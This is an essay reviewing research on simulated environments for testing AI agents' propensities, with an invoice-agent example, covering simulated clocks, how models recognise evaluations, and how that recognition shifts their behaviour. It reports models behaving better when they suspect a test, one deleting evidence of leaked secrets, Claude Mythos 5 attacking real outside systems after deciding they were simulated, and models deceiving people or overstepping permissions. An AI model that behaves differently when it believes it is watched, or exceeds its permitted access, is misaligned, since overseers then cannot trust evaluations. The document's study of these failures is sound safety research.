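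- **Programs that the false clock does not reach.** If one command is statically linked and another is not, they can give dates that are months apart.
- **Certificates.** A website proves its identity with a certificate that is valid only between two dates. If the simulated date is in April and the site received its certificate in July, a program will reject the certificate as not yet valid.
- **File dates.** Software that the testers installed in September carries September dates, so in a simulated April it comes from the future.
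- **Outside servers.** Web servers usually send the current date with each reply, and a news site shows the real day's headlines.
- **Empty nights.** A real accounts mailbox receives newsletters, automatic bank notices and the odd late email from a colleague. If every message in six weeks arrived during office hours, the agent could notice the pattern when it searched old mail.

Most of these problems are easy to fix. If the test starts on the real date and runs forward, all the installed files are in the past and most certificates are still valid. Blocking the sandbox's access to outside servers keeps their dates out of the test, and mock services can take the time from the simulated clock. Mail that arrives at night adds almost no running time if it lands in the mailbox without waking the agent, because the clock stops only for an instant.

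Consistent dates remove the contradictions that an agent could find by checking, but they don't guarantee that it will believe its situation is real. One model has taken a true date as proof that its situation was staged.

### Idle hours in which the agent might act

A simulation can skip a quiet night without losing anything if the real harness would have left the agent switched off. But if the harness wakes the agent regularly, for instance to check for mail, the simulation misses whatever the agent would have done on those turns. Suppose the furniture maker's harness wakes the invoice agent every half hour between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. The agent then has 28 turns a night with no assigned work and nobody around. It might use one of them to go back through old ledger entries, find the double payment before day 23 and either report it or quietly relabel it.

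Testers can put the wake-ups on SCLATE's list of events, but the extra turns cost money and take time. Thirty nights of 28 turns each make 840 turns, more than twice MetaClaw's 346 rounds. If each turn took a minute, roughly the median for a MetaClaw round, they would add 14 hours to the run. Testers could save money by including the wake-ups on only a few randomly chosen nights, but they might then miss a rare action.

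With a simulated clock, agents also don't experience waiting for something that never comes. In 20 of SentinelBench's 100 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. Maldaner and colleagues tested six combinations of model and waiting tool, and in five of them agents passed at least 95% of these tasks. The sixth, GPT-5.4 with the fixed pause, passed 70%. When it failed, it had often given up early and told the user that it had not found what it was looking for.

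Suppose a supplier asks the invoice agent to send payments to a new bank account, and the agent writes back for confirmation. The supplier never replies, and the testers want to know whether the agent eventually pays anyway. With a hybrid clock, the agent's next turn comes with the next event, which might be an unrelated email two days later, so it has few chances to drop the confirmation requirement or decide that it has waited long enough. If the real agent would check every hour, the test should include those checks, even though nothing happens in them.

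### Deadlines that no longer press

If the simulated clock stops while a model thinks, the model has unlimited time to think. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of Tang and colleagues' tasks with the Paused Clock, 30% with the Token Clock and 14% with the Wall Clock. Older models showed a similar effect on Gaia2's Time scenarios. GPT-5 at high effort passed 34.4% of them when thinking took no simulated time, and none when it did.

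Pausing the clock while a model responds can change which model looks better. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a simpler model that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the game waited for it, but when the game kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100, against 13.5 for Jev.

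*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separated the effect of an expiring opportunity from the effect of a changing screen. The agent saw the same screen changes on the same schedule in both conditions. It succeeded 96% of the time when its opportunity to respond stayed open until it acted, and 29% when the opportunity could expire.

Unlike invoices, these tasks call for a response within seconds. The same issue could still affect a propensity test, because time pressure is a plausible reason for an agent to skip a check or gloss over a mistake. If the bank stops accepting payments at 5 p.m. and the agent finishes its work by 10:24 a.m., the deadline doesn't affect its behavior. To restore the pressure, testers would have to give the agent more work or deliver the urgent invoices at 4:50 p.m.

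A clock that runs at real speed has the opposite problem, because any delay at the model provider uses up the agent's working day. If the provider's servers stalled for half an hour at 4:45 p.m., the agent would miss the bank's deadline. It would then have to explain a late payment, which would give the test a second, unplanned honeypot. Froger and colleagues handle outages by pausing the simulated clock while they wait for the model's response, then moving it forward by the time the response should have taken to generate. The same correction would be useful in a long run, where at least one such delay is likely.

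### An end that the agent can see coming

SCLATE's loop stops when no events remain and nothing is busy. SCLATE runs the scheduler under a separate user account, so the agent does not have permission to read the list of events. The agent may still be able to guess when the test will end, for example if the finance manager's calendar is full until the last Friday of the run and blank after that, and no invoice falls due later.

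Maldaner and colleagues designed their 20 tasks in which nothing happens partly to penalise agents that exploit knowing when the simulation will end. An agent that knew its simulation would end after ten minutes could wait until the last few seconds and then announce that the event had happened. In an ordinary SentinelBench task this would often be correct, because the event usually comes before the end.

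For the invoice agent, a visible end could make concealment safer, because an agent that expects everything to stop on day 30 has no reason to expect the year-end accounts to expose a false deposit. Testers can fill the calendar and payment schedule for several months beyond the last day, which requires some extra mock data but no extra running time. To check whether the visible end matters, they can branch from the evening of day 22 with two versions of the records, one that stops at day 30 and one that continues into the next year, and compare how often the agent conceals the payment.

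## How often agents recognise a simulation, and from what

The invoice agent could notice that all its suppliers write in the same style, or that the bank's records disagree with its own notes, and still keep working as if the furniture maker were real. To find out whether agents treat such cues as signs of a test, researchers ask a model to classify a transcript as a test or real use, look for unprompted suspicion in its reasoning, or read its internal activations.

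### Three measurements and what they miss

Souly and colleagues question models directly. They either show a model two transcripts in random order and ask which is more likely to come from a test, or load one transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just done the work, and ask whether it was a test. The answers indicate what a model can work out when asked, but an agent working on a task may never consider the question. Asking can also make a model suspect a test when it otherwise would not have. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether models answer honestly.

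Testers can also have another language model search the agent's reasoning and messages for remarks about being in a test, without asking the agent anything. This finds unprompted suspicion, but only if the agent writes it down and the testers can read it. Souly and colleagues, for example, recorded no such remarks from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning. A remark also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent believes it is in a test. The models often mentioned the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

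Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on how often agents recognise a simulation, and prompted classification as probably nearer an upper bound. The two can differ widely.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from these numbers whether the text comes from a test. According to Li and colleagues, Nguyen and others did this with Llama-3.3-70B in 2025, and Chaudhary and others found that probe results vary predictably with model size in four families of open models. A probe doesn't depend on what the model says, but it needs the model's weights, which outside testers lack for most leading models. It may also detect a difference that the model doesn't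 use, such as more formal wording in the tests.

### What an AUROC measures

Prompted classification usually gives each transcript a score, such as the share of five questions to which the model answered "evaluation". Researchers often summarise these scores as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half.

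Suppose three test transcripts score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0. There are nine ways to pair a test transcript with a real one. The test transcript has the higher score in eight of them, and the exception is the pair with 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore

$$\frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

A model that guessed would score about 0.5, and one that ranked every test above every real transcript would score 1.

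AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the questions led the model to rate every transcript as more likely to be a test, raising all six scores by 0.2, the AUROC would still be 0.89. Li and colleagues chose the measure partly for this reason, though they concede that it does not help if the questions raise some scores more than others. An AUROC of 0.89 describes how well a model ranks one particular collection of transcripts, so it does not mean that an agent knows it is in a test 89% of the time.

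### From Needham to EvalDetectBench

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine models. Li and colleagues report that the study's best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

*EvalDetectBench* uses an updated collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It also changes how the questions are chosen. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20, tried them on a fifth of the collection, and then chose up to five for each judge (the model that classifies the transcripts). This raised AUROC by up to 0.08, so the fixed questions had understated how well some models could recognise tests.

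The 12 judges scored between 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three closed families, the newest model scored highest. All 12 came out by March 2026, so current models may well do better.

The mix of transcripts makes the overall figure hard to apply to a multi-day test. Only 98 of the 413 test transcripts show an agent using tools, and the rest resemble chats, many of them short questions and answers. Agent work makes up a larger share of the real transcripts (145 of 333), so a judge that simply rated every chat as more likely to be a test than any agent transcript would get an AUROC of about 0.60. More importantly, recognising an exam question is different from recognising a fake accounts department, so a tester with a 30-day sandbox would have to measure how often agents recognise that sandbox as a simulation.

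Li and colleagues also found that the score depends on which model wrote the real transcript. They had six models each judge about 50 real coding sessions by each of the six. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, even though all the sessions were real. All six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use, and they showed little preference for models from their own family. Most of the effect came from the models' style rather than the tasks their users had set. The effect remained when the judge rewrote as many as the last nine messages of a session.

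This matters if the furniture maker has real records from an older agent and the testers compare them with a newer agent's simulated month. Some of the apparent difference between the office and the sandbox would come from the two models writing differently. Running the same model in both places would avoid most of this.

A judge can also give opposite answers about the same transcript depending on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind certain programming and office tasks, it classified at most 5% of them as tests, but more than 89% when they asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark. In one transcript, a spreadsheet task included a note that somebody would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive, while GPT-5.4 pointed out that real workflows have review criteria too. A model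 can apparently recognise an artificial origin and still regard the work as practical, so testers should report the wording of the question along with the score.

### Suspicion of the task and suspicion of the environment

Souly and colleagues designed their case study to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. They took records of their institute's use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and had a language model summarise each session as a task. They then gave models these ordinary tasks in an artificial environment, with a simulated user and emulated tools. They used the same evaluation scaffolding for their scenarios about sabotaging safety research.

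When models had to tell the ordinary simulated sessions from the original real ones, most scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62%. The scaffolding, which had been hard to get right, copies Claude Code's tools and way of managing context. Sonnet 4.5 judged its transcripts less test-like than those of the unmodified software 74% of the time.

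All the models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the real sessions. Their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject. The same scaffolding had been nearly undetectable with ordinary tasks, so the sabotage tasks probably caused most of the suspicion.

This comparison warrants caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, so the writer effect that Li and colleagues found could have influenced the results. A score well below 50% would also suggest that a model had noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The simulator may do better when it follows a summary of a real session than when it has to invent an entire sabotage scenario. If so, the surroundings in the sabotage scenarios would have been less convincing too.

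Unprompted remarks were less common. The preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These averages include abandoned versions of a conversation, because the model running the test could rewind and try another approach when the agent became suspicious. Rates in the final versions were generally lower. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that rewinding may sometimes find a version in which that model missed the agent's suspicion, rather than one in which the agent had none. Testers who replayed day 23 of the invoice test until the agent stopped mentioning tests would have the same problem.

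### Artefacts that give a test away

*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (Ivanov, 2025) collects the features that led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate a scenario as a likely test. The scenarios came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In them, an agent finds out that its company's goal conflicts with its own and that it has access to the settings of the system monitoring it. The model's estimates of the probability that these scenarios were tests ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, compared with mostly 0.10 to 0.35 for Ivanov's own real prompts to agents.

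The table shows five of the ten features that Claude named in its reasoning, with an inference about whether the invoice test shares them.

| Feature | How often Claude named it | In the invoice test? |
|---|---|---|
| Later instructions contradict the system prompt | 97% | No, unless the manager asks for something that breaks the reporting rule |
| Threats to the AI if it disobeys | 89% | No |
| Monitoring tools and suspicious technical details | 83% | Only if the ledger's settings draw attention to its logs |
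| Emails and documents embedded in the prompt | 74% | No, because the agent opens its own mail |
| Everything needed for a perfect test case | 31% | Yes: the request, the statement and the editable ledger come together on day 23 |

Most of these features belong to the task or its presentation. Ivanov tried making the prompts up to four times longer, softening the dilemma and adding jargon and typing errors. Together, these changes reduced the probability only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Four or five rounds of rewriting lowered it to about 0.75 to 0.80, but by then the scenarios had changed too much to serve as tests. The improvement may be larger than it looks. A reader who had worked on similar tests commented that recent Claude models tended to give either 0.7 to 0.9 or 0.1 to 0.3, with a sudden drop once an environment became realistic enough.

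A model's stated reasons for calling a scenario a test may not be its actual ones. Another reader noted that real users almost never ask a model whether it is in a test, so the question itself is strong evidence of one, and the reasons could be rationalisations. One of Ivanov's observations is more informative because he changed the scenario. When he let the rewriting model drop the conflict between goals, which the testers wanted to study, Claude stopped classifying the scenario as a test.

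Souly and colleagues argue that some suspicion of this kind may be unavoidable. Many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows how people use it could reasonably conclude that such work is a test, however realistic it looks. The argument is persuasive for sabotage inside an AI company but less so for the invoice agent, since firms do use agents for bookkeeping and suppliers do sometimes get paid twice. If that agent became suspicious on day 23, the testers should check their scenario for flaws before concluding that the suspicion was unavoidable.

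### What agents remark on while they work

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) has the closest published setting to the simulated office, a workplace on Slack, the company chat service. Personal agents staffed a project on behalf of four employees, with a fifth agent as manager and a simulated clock. Two employees had privately refused to work with a third, so their agents had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and getting the job done. The researchers scanned the reasoning of 350 agents across 70 runs with seven open models.

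A first scan flagged 140 agents and listed 3,768 suspicious-looking sentences, but almost two thirds of these were accurate within the story. For example, an agent that wrote "I'm event-driven" was right, because it was software that started running when messages arrived. After removing the accurate sentences, Taraz and colleagues counted 90 agents (26%) that treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. Another 38 (11%) treated only the workings of the environment as simulated. The invoice agent also knows that it runs in a harness, so searching its reasoning for words like "simulated" would overcount in the same way.

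Of the 90 agents that suspected a test, 73 reasoned about what the situation was for, and one wrote that the test probably wanted it to keep a secret. This looks like suspicion of the task, which contained an obvious dilemma. But 58 of them also treated the people, the world or the data as made up, often because of an odd detail. One agent thought that the environment might have prepared the manager's reply in advance. (An agent can count under both headings.)

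Most of the 38 agents that noticed only the simulation remarked that the clock moved forward with each tool call. One calculated that, at five seconds a check, it could check for messages 48 times in four minutes. Thirty of the 38 ran on GLM models, whose agents seldom suspected a test. About 70% of agents on the two DeepSeek models did suspect one, making up 71 of the 90 that did so, while no other model's rate exceeded 18%. Because the rates differ so much, an average across models is a poor guide to any particular agent.

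In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents look after the crew of a simulated habitat. Early versions had a frozen clock, placeholder names, and equipment that read zero because the plant had never run, and agents took these as signs of a simulation. The researchers ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agents arrived, made each tool call advance the clock a little, and corrected the other faults. After that, only three of 672 episodes had reports containing the word "simulation" or a close variant, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of the three.

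The researchers made all these repairs together, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered. It also covers only the agents' written reports, and an agent could have had doubts it did not report. The researchers' new clock behaves much like the one that revealed Taraz and colleagues' workplace as a simulation, which suggests that testers can introduce one cue while removing another. A clock that follows real time while the agent works would avoid both cues.

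In *SayDo* (2026), models controlling simulated robots rarely remarked that the environment was simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. Their reasoning suggested that they suspected an evaluation in 19% of single-turn hazardous episodes, but in only 6% of hazardous episodes in which the model acted, saw the result and acted again. Perhaps a model wonders less about its situation when it has work to do. However, the single-turn episodes also differ in other ways, and most of those showing suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

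Mock tools have also prompted remarks about simulation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on tests by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. Two models acted as agents in tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and all the tools were synthetic. The testers didn't count such remarks systematically, but on the 156 English tasks they noticed at least two instances in which one model appeared aware of a simulation and at least five with the other. Seah and colleagues attribute many of these to the design of the tools. The tools did not seem to be the cause in one case, where an agent invented an identity for an official application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

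### What an agent can find when it looks

Most of these agents were not trying to discover where they were. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to learn as much as possible about how and why it had been deployed.

The agent identified the institute by name and inferred the full name of an employee operating the agent. It also identified the company hosting the sandbox and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. From this and what it already knew about the institute's work, it concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The researchers tried to close the leaks after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the information.

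This tested the agent's ability, since the researchers had asked it to investigate. An invoice agent would have no reason to look so hard unless it was already suspicious, but over 30 days it has many more chances to come across such information by accident, for example while finding out why a program had failed. Removing every trace of the testers isn't a complete solution, because AISI warns that a nearly empty environment can also suggest a test. The furniture maker's computer should therefore also contain the clutter a real one would have.

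### Switching one shortcut at a time

This evidence shows that agents can recognise simulations, but not how much each shortcut helps them do so. To find that out, testers need to change one shortcut and keep everything else the same.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which a language model plays the user and writes the tools' replies. To make that model more convincing, they had it draft several versions of each action, which a copy of the tested model criticised and compared. Separately, they gave the agent the harness of a real coding product. They measured how often the tested model judged a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one. A rate of 50% would mean that it found simulated transcripts as realistic as real ones overall.

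In coding scenarios, the real harness alone raised this rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Across a wider set of scenarios, the better simulator alone raised it from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In the coding scenarios, using both worked better than using either one for every model tested, so several things give a simulation away at once. However, the same model played the user and the tools, so the experiment cannot show which of the two was unconvincing. In one comparison, conversations three to five times the usual length scored poorly on realism with two of three models. Ahlqvist and colleagues think that length may explain this, in which case a 30-day run could have the same problem.

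The test for the invoice agent could consist of entering invoices in the ledger for five workdays. It should not include a honeypot, because if the task itself made the agent suspicious, that could hide the effect of the shortcuts. It should also leave out payments, since testers cannot set up a real bank. All versions would use the same invoices and the same agent.

| Version | People | Services | State | Clock |
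|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Simulated | Mocked | Restored from a snapshot on day 3 | Real speed |
| Real people | **Human staff** | Mocked | Restored on day 3 | Real speed |
| Real services | Simulated | **Self-hosted software** | Restored on day 3 | Real speed |
| Unbroken state | Simulated | Mocked | **Never restored** | Real speed |
| Clock jumps | Simulated | Mocked | Restored on day 3 | **Skips idle time** |

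Each version differs from the base in one respect, shown in bold. The base runs at real speed because testers cannot fast-forward human staff. A sixth version, with human staff, real software, unbroken state and a real clock, would measure how often the agent suspects a test when almost nothing is artificial. Without it, the testers might blame a shortcut for suspicion that the agent would have anyway.

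During each run, the testers would scan the agent's reasoning for unprompted suspicion that it was in a simulation. Afterwards, they would ask a copy of the agent directly whether it thought the run was simulated, so that the question could not affect the run. With an open model, they could also use a probe, provided they had trained it on other material.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between suspicion rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

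$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. If the agent suspected a test in 26% of base runs and 10% of runs with human staff, the testers would need 87 runs of each. At two hours of human work a day, the runs with human staff would take 870 hours. To detect a difference between 15% and 10%, they would need about 680 runs of each. (All these rates are invented.) Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and the evidence for the individual shortcuts is uneven.

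| Shortcut | Nearest evidence about recognition | Has anyone switched it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | Agents in the Slack workplace sometimes treated people, world or data as made up | No: the Petri experiment changed the user and the tools together |
| Mock services and emulated tools | Remarks in the joint exercise; OpenAI's comparison of real and simulated tool replies | Partly, for emulated tools, with a model that read single turns; not for hand-written mocks |
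| Snapshots | Models disowned invented histories; habitat agents noticed equipment that had never run | No: neither case involved restoring an agent's own genuine state |
| Simulated clock | Agents in the Slack workplace noticed time advancing with each tool call | No: the comparison of runs with and without jumps measured timing and success |

The clock would be the easiest cue to investigate. If the agent's reasoning from SCLATE's runs with and without time jumps still exists, researchers could search it for signs that the agent suspected a simulation, without running anything again, though this would cover only single sessions.

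## How believing in a simulation changes what an agent does

An invoice agent that suspects it is in a simulation may conceal a double payment less often, because it expects to be watched, or more often, because it thinks no real money has gone missing.

How far this distorts the measured rate depends on the size of the change and on how often the agent is suspicious. If $a$ is the share of runs in which the agent suspects a simulation when it makes its choice, then

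$$\text{observed rate} = a\,r_{\text{suspects}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{does not}}$$

where the two values of $r$ are the rates of misbehaviour in runs with and without suspicion. Say the agent is suspicious in 40% of runs and conceals the error in 10% of the others. If suspicion lowers its rate to 2%, the testers observe 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%. If suspicion raises its rate to 30%, they observe 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

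The two reactions can also cancel out. If the rate were 2% in half of the suspicious runs and 18% in the other half, the observed rate would be 10%, and the test would look undistorted even though suspicion had affected 40% of the runs.

An agent may also suspect a simulation when its work is real. If it does so in a share $b$ of its real work and reacts as it does in the test, the test is wrong by $(a-b)(r_{\text{suspects}}-r_{\text{does not}})$. With $b$ = 10%, the real rates in the first two examples would be 9.2% and 12%. Assuming that $b$ is zero is a mistake, because in 2026 several models that had reached the real internet took it for a simulation.

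### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence that suspecting a test can improve a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have long since replaced. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo Research examined an early version and found that, in at least some cases, the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed strong awareness of being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

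Anthropic tried to reduce the awareness directly. Its researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations associated with the idea of a test. They found one by taking the activations for a sentence describing an AI being tested and subtracting those for a sentence describing an AI talking to a user. They found others with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, such as "living in a simulation or dream". They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction while the model worked, trying 14 such patterns one at a time.

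| Test | Unmodified model voiced suspicion | Unmodified model misbehaved | Misbehaved with a pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| 50 research-sabotage tasks | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial-crime tasks | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the patterns made the model voice suspicion less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misbehaviour. Ten random patterns of comparable strength led to none, so the increase in misbehaviour was not just due to disturbing the model. In one honeypot, the model had shared company secrets with students and could delete the evidence while logging was off. Normally it refused to delete the evidence and promised to be open about what it had done. With one pattern suppressed, it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. The model had not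 mentioned a test even in its normal answer, which suggests that suspicion can affect behaviour without appearing in the text.

The formula shows that the original finding of zero misbehaviour proved little. Suppose the model would misbehave on 8% of the honeypots when unsuspecting and on none when suspicious. If it were suspicious on 80% of them, the overall rate would be 1.6%, and a test with 100 honeypots would find no misbehaviour about a fifth of the time ($0.984^{100} \approx 0.20$).

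However, 8% may not be the true rate for an unsuspecting model. Anthropic chose the strength of the intervention by trial and error, and 8% was the highest of 14 results, so it is likely to be an overestimate. A pattern could also combine awareness of a test with something closer to ethics, although the sentences used to find the patterns did not mention good or bad conduct. The model that deleted the files did so without reasoning about it, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these tests, and Anthropic suggests that the intervention may have impaired its thinking.

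Even with suspicion suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tasks. Suppressing suspicion had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases raising its misbehaviour rate on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained some of the improvement during training and better behaviour explained the rest, which seems fair.

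Anthropic also ran 50 longer audits, in which another model improvised the situation. Suppressing some of the patterns again increased concerning behaviour. For example, the tested model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Mostly it became more likely to follow harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

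### SayDo's comparison

*SayDo* provides newer but weaker evidence. This benchmark gives models harmless-sounding instructions for a robot in a scene that contains a danger. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out the dangerous action in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The figures were 25% and 38% for Kimi K3, and 57% and 63% for Qwen3.8-27B.

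These differences are only correlations. Each task comes in six settings, which range from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. DeepSeek suspected a test in 61% of the episodes about an imagined robot and acted unsafely in 2% of them. When it controlled the arm, it suspected a test in 29% of episodes and acted unsafely in 80%. Many of its suspicious episodes therefore come from a setting where it nearly always acted safely.

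Even if suspicion had no effect within any setting, this uneven mix would give DeepSeek unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap between its observed rates. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 56% and 63%, almost exactly the observed rates.

The rest of DeepSeek's gap could also have a common cause, since an obvious danger gives a model reason both to refuse and to wonder whether somebody planted the danger. To find out whether suspicion itself changes behaviour, testers have to vary the model's suspicion while keeping the task the same, as Anthropic tried to do with Sonnet 4.5.

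Suspecting a simulation did not always make DeepSeek careful. In one episode, the instruction was to mix two liquids, which would release chlorine gas. The model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, where refusing might be correct, but then decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

### A true date as proof of staging

The best-documented cases in which a model treated real systems as unreal come from security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which its models attacked real organisations' systems during "capture the flag" exercises. In these exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake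 had left a connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 caused one of the incidents by publishing malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Early in the run, it recognised in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates it saw, and because the computers gave the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine.

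A model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so a correct date can look to it like a date in the future. In one of Anthropic's later simulated tests, a model dismissed dates in 2026 because it assumed the real year was 2025. Even a simulated clock that starts on today's date may therefore give the agent a reason to suspect a simulation.

Anthropic's July report took the models' reasoning largely at face value. It said they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise, and it called this belief arguably reasonable. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

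In early September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that covered a fourth incident and withdrew part of that account. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had favoured the view that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

In one of the new experiments, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool replies that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise had not addressed whether it was real.

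This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question, while the original agent was busy with its task. The copies also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original agent a reason to require stronger evidence that the systems were real.

That instruction can't easily explain why the model's answers changed during the run, though. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. About 180 actions later, it did so in only about 15%, although it had seen more evidence of the real internet by then.

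The rate fell to almost zero after the harness first compacted the context, then jumped to about 40% after the second time. Summaries may therefore affect whether an agent suspects a simulation, as well as how it remembers its instructions. If the invoice agent's notes from one evening called the furniture maker a simulation, the agent might start the next morning with that assumption.

### Editing the evidence and running the model again

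If the models misbehaved because they thought nothing was real, better evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which meant going back to a chosen point in a recorded run, changing what the model had seen or written, and letting it continue. When the continuation lasted more than one step, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies.

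| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Certificates and similar details made the internet look more real | The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; it took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs either way |
| Mythos 5 | One line stated outright that the system was on the public internet | It never published the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs |
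| Internal research model | None | It stopped within 10 actions in 5.5% of runs |
| Internal research model | The real company's name became a fictional one | It stopped in 0% of runs |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real | It stopped in 100% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showed that the target was a long-established business | It still acted against the target in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record |
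| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice stated that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in about 23% of runs, mostly by only reading data |

The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos 5 misbehaved because nothing seemed real, since its behaviour stayed the same when its stated belief changed. It sometimes wrote that the internet looked real and that it would proceed anyway. A plain statement did stop it from using its original route, so belief still mattered, but perhaps only when the evidence was conclusive.

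The behaviour of the internal research model, an unreleased system about as capable as Mythos 5, seems to have depended more on whether it believed the systems were real. In the original run, it recognised a real company and stopped, which the July report presented as encouraging. The reruns suggest that this was luck, since the model usually carried on from the same point. The 100% figure shows only what the model does once it has accepted that the systems are real, because Anthropic wrote that belief into its reasoning, and in practice the model rarely accepted this.

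Whether the target was real hardly affected what Opus 4.7 did. In 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, it agreed that the target was a real company, but it usually assumed that it had permission, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An agent can therefore correctly believe that its surroundings are real and still misbehave because it is wrong about what it is allowed to do.

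Anthropic suspects that the models also carried on because they had already started. In reruns where its researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder.

The tasks also gave the models little chance to stop honestly. The internal research model had lost access to its target and had no way to end the exercise. When Anthropic added a command for giving up without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing the target. This effect comes from the situation, since having no way to stop would matter whatever the model believed.

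### A simulated replication

Anthropic also built a fictional version of the incidents to compare its models. The task again had no solution within the permitted systems, and a language model simulated the rest of the internet. The researchers counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer two did clearly better than Mythos 5 but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which took such actions in 21% and 22% of runs.

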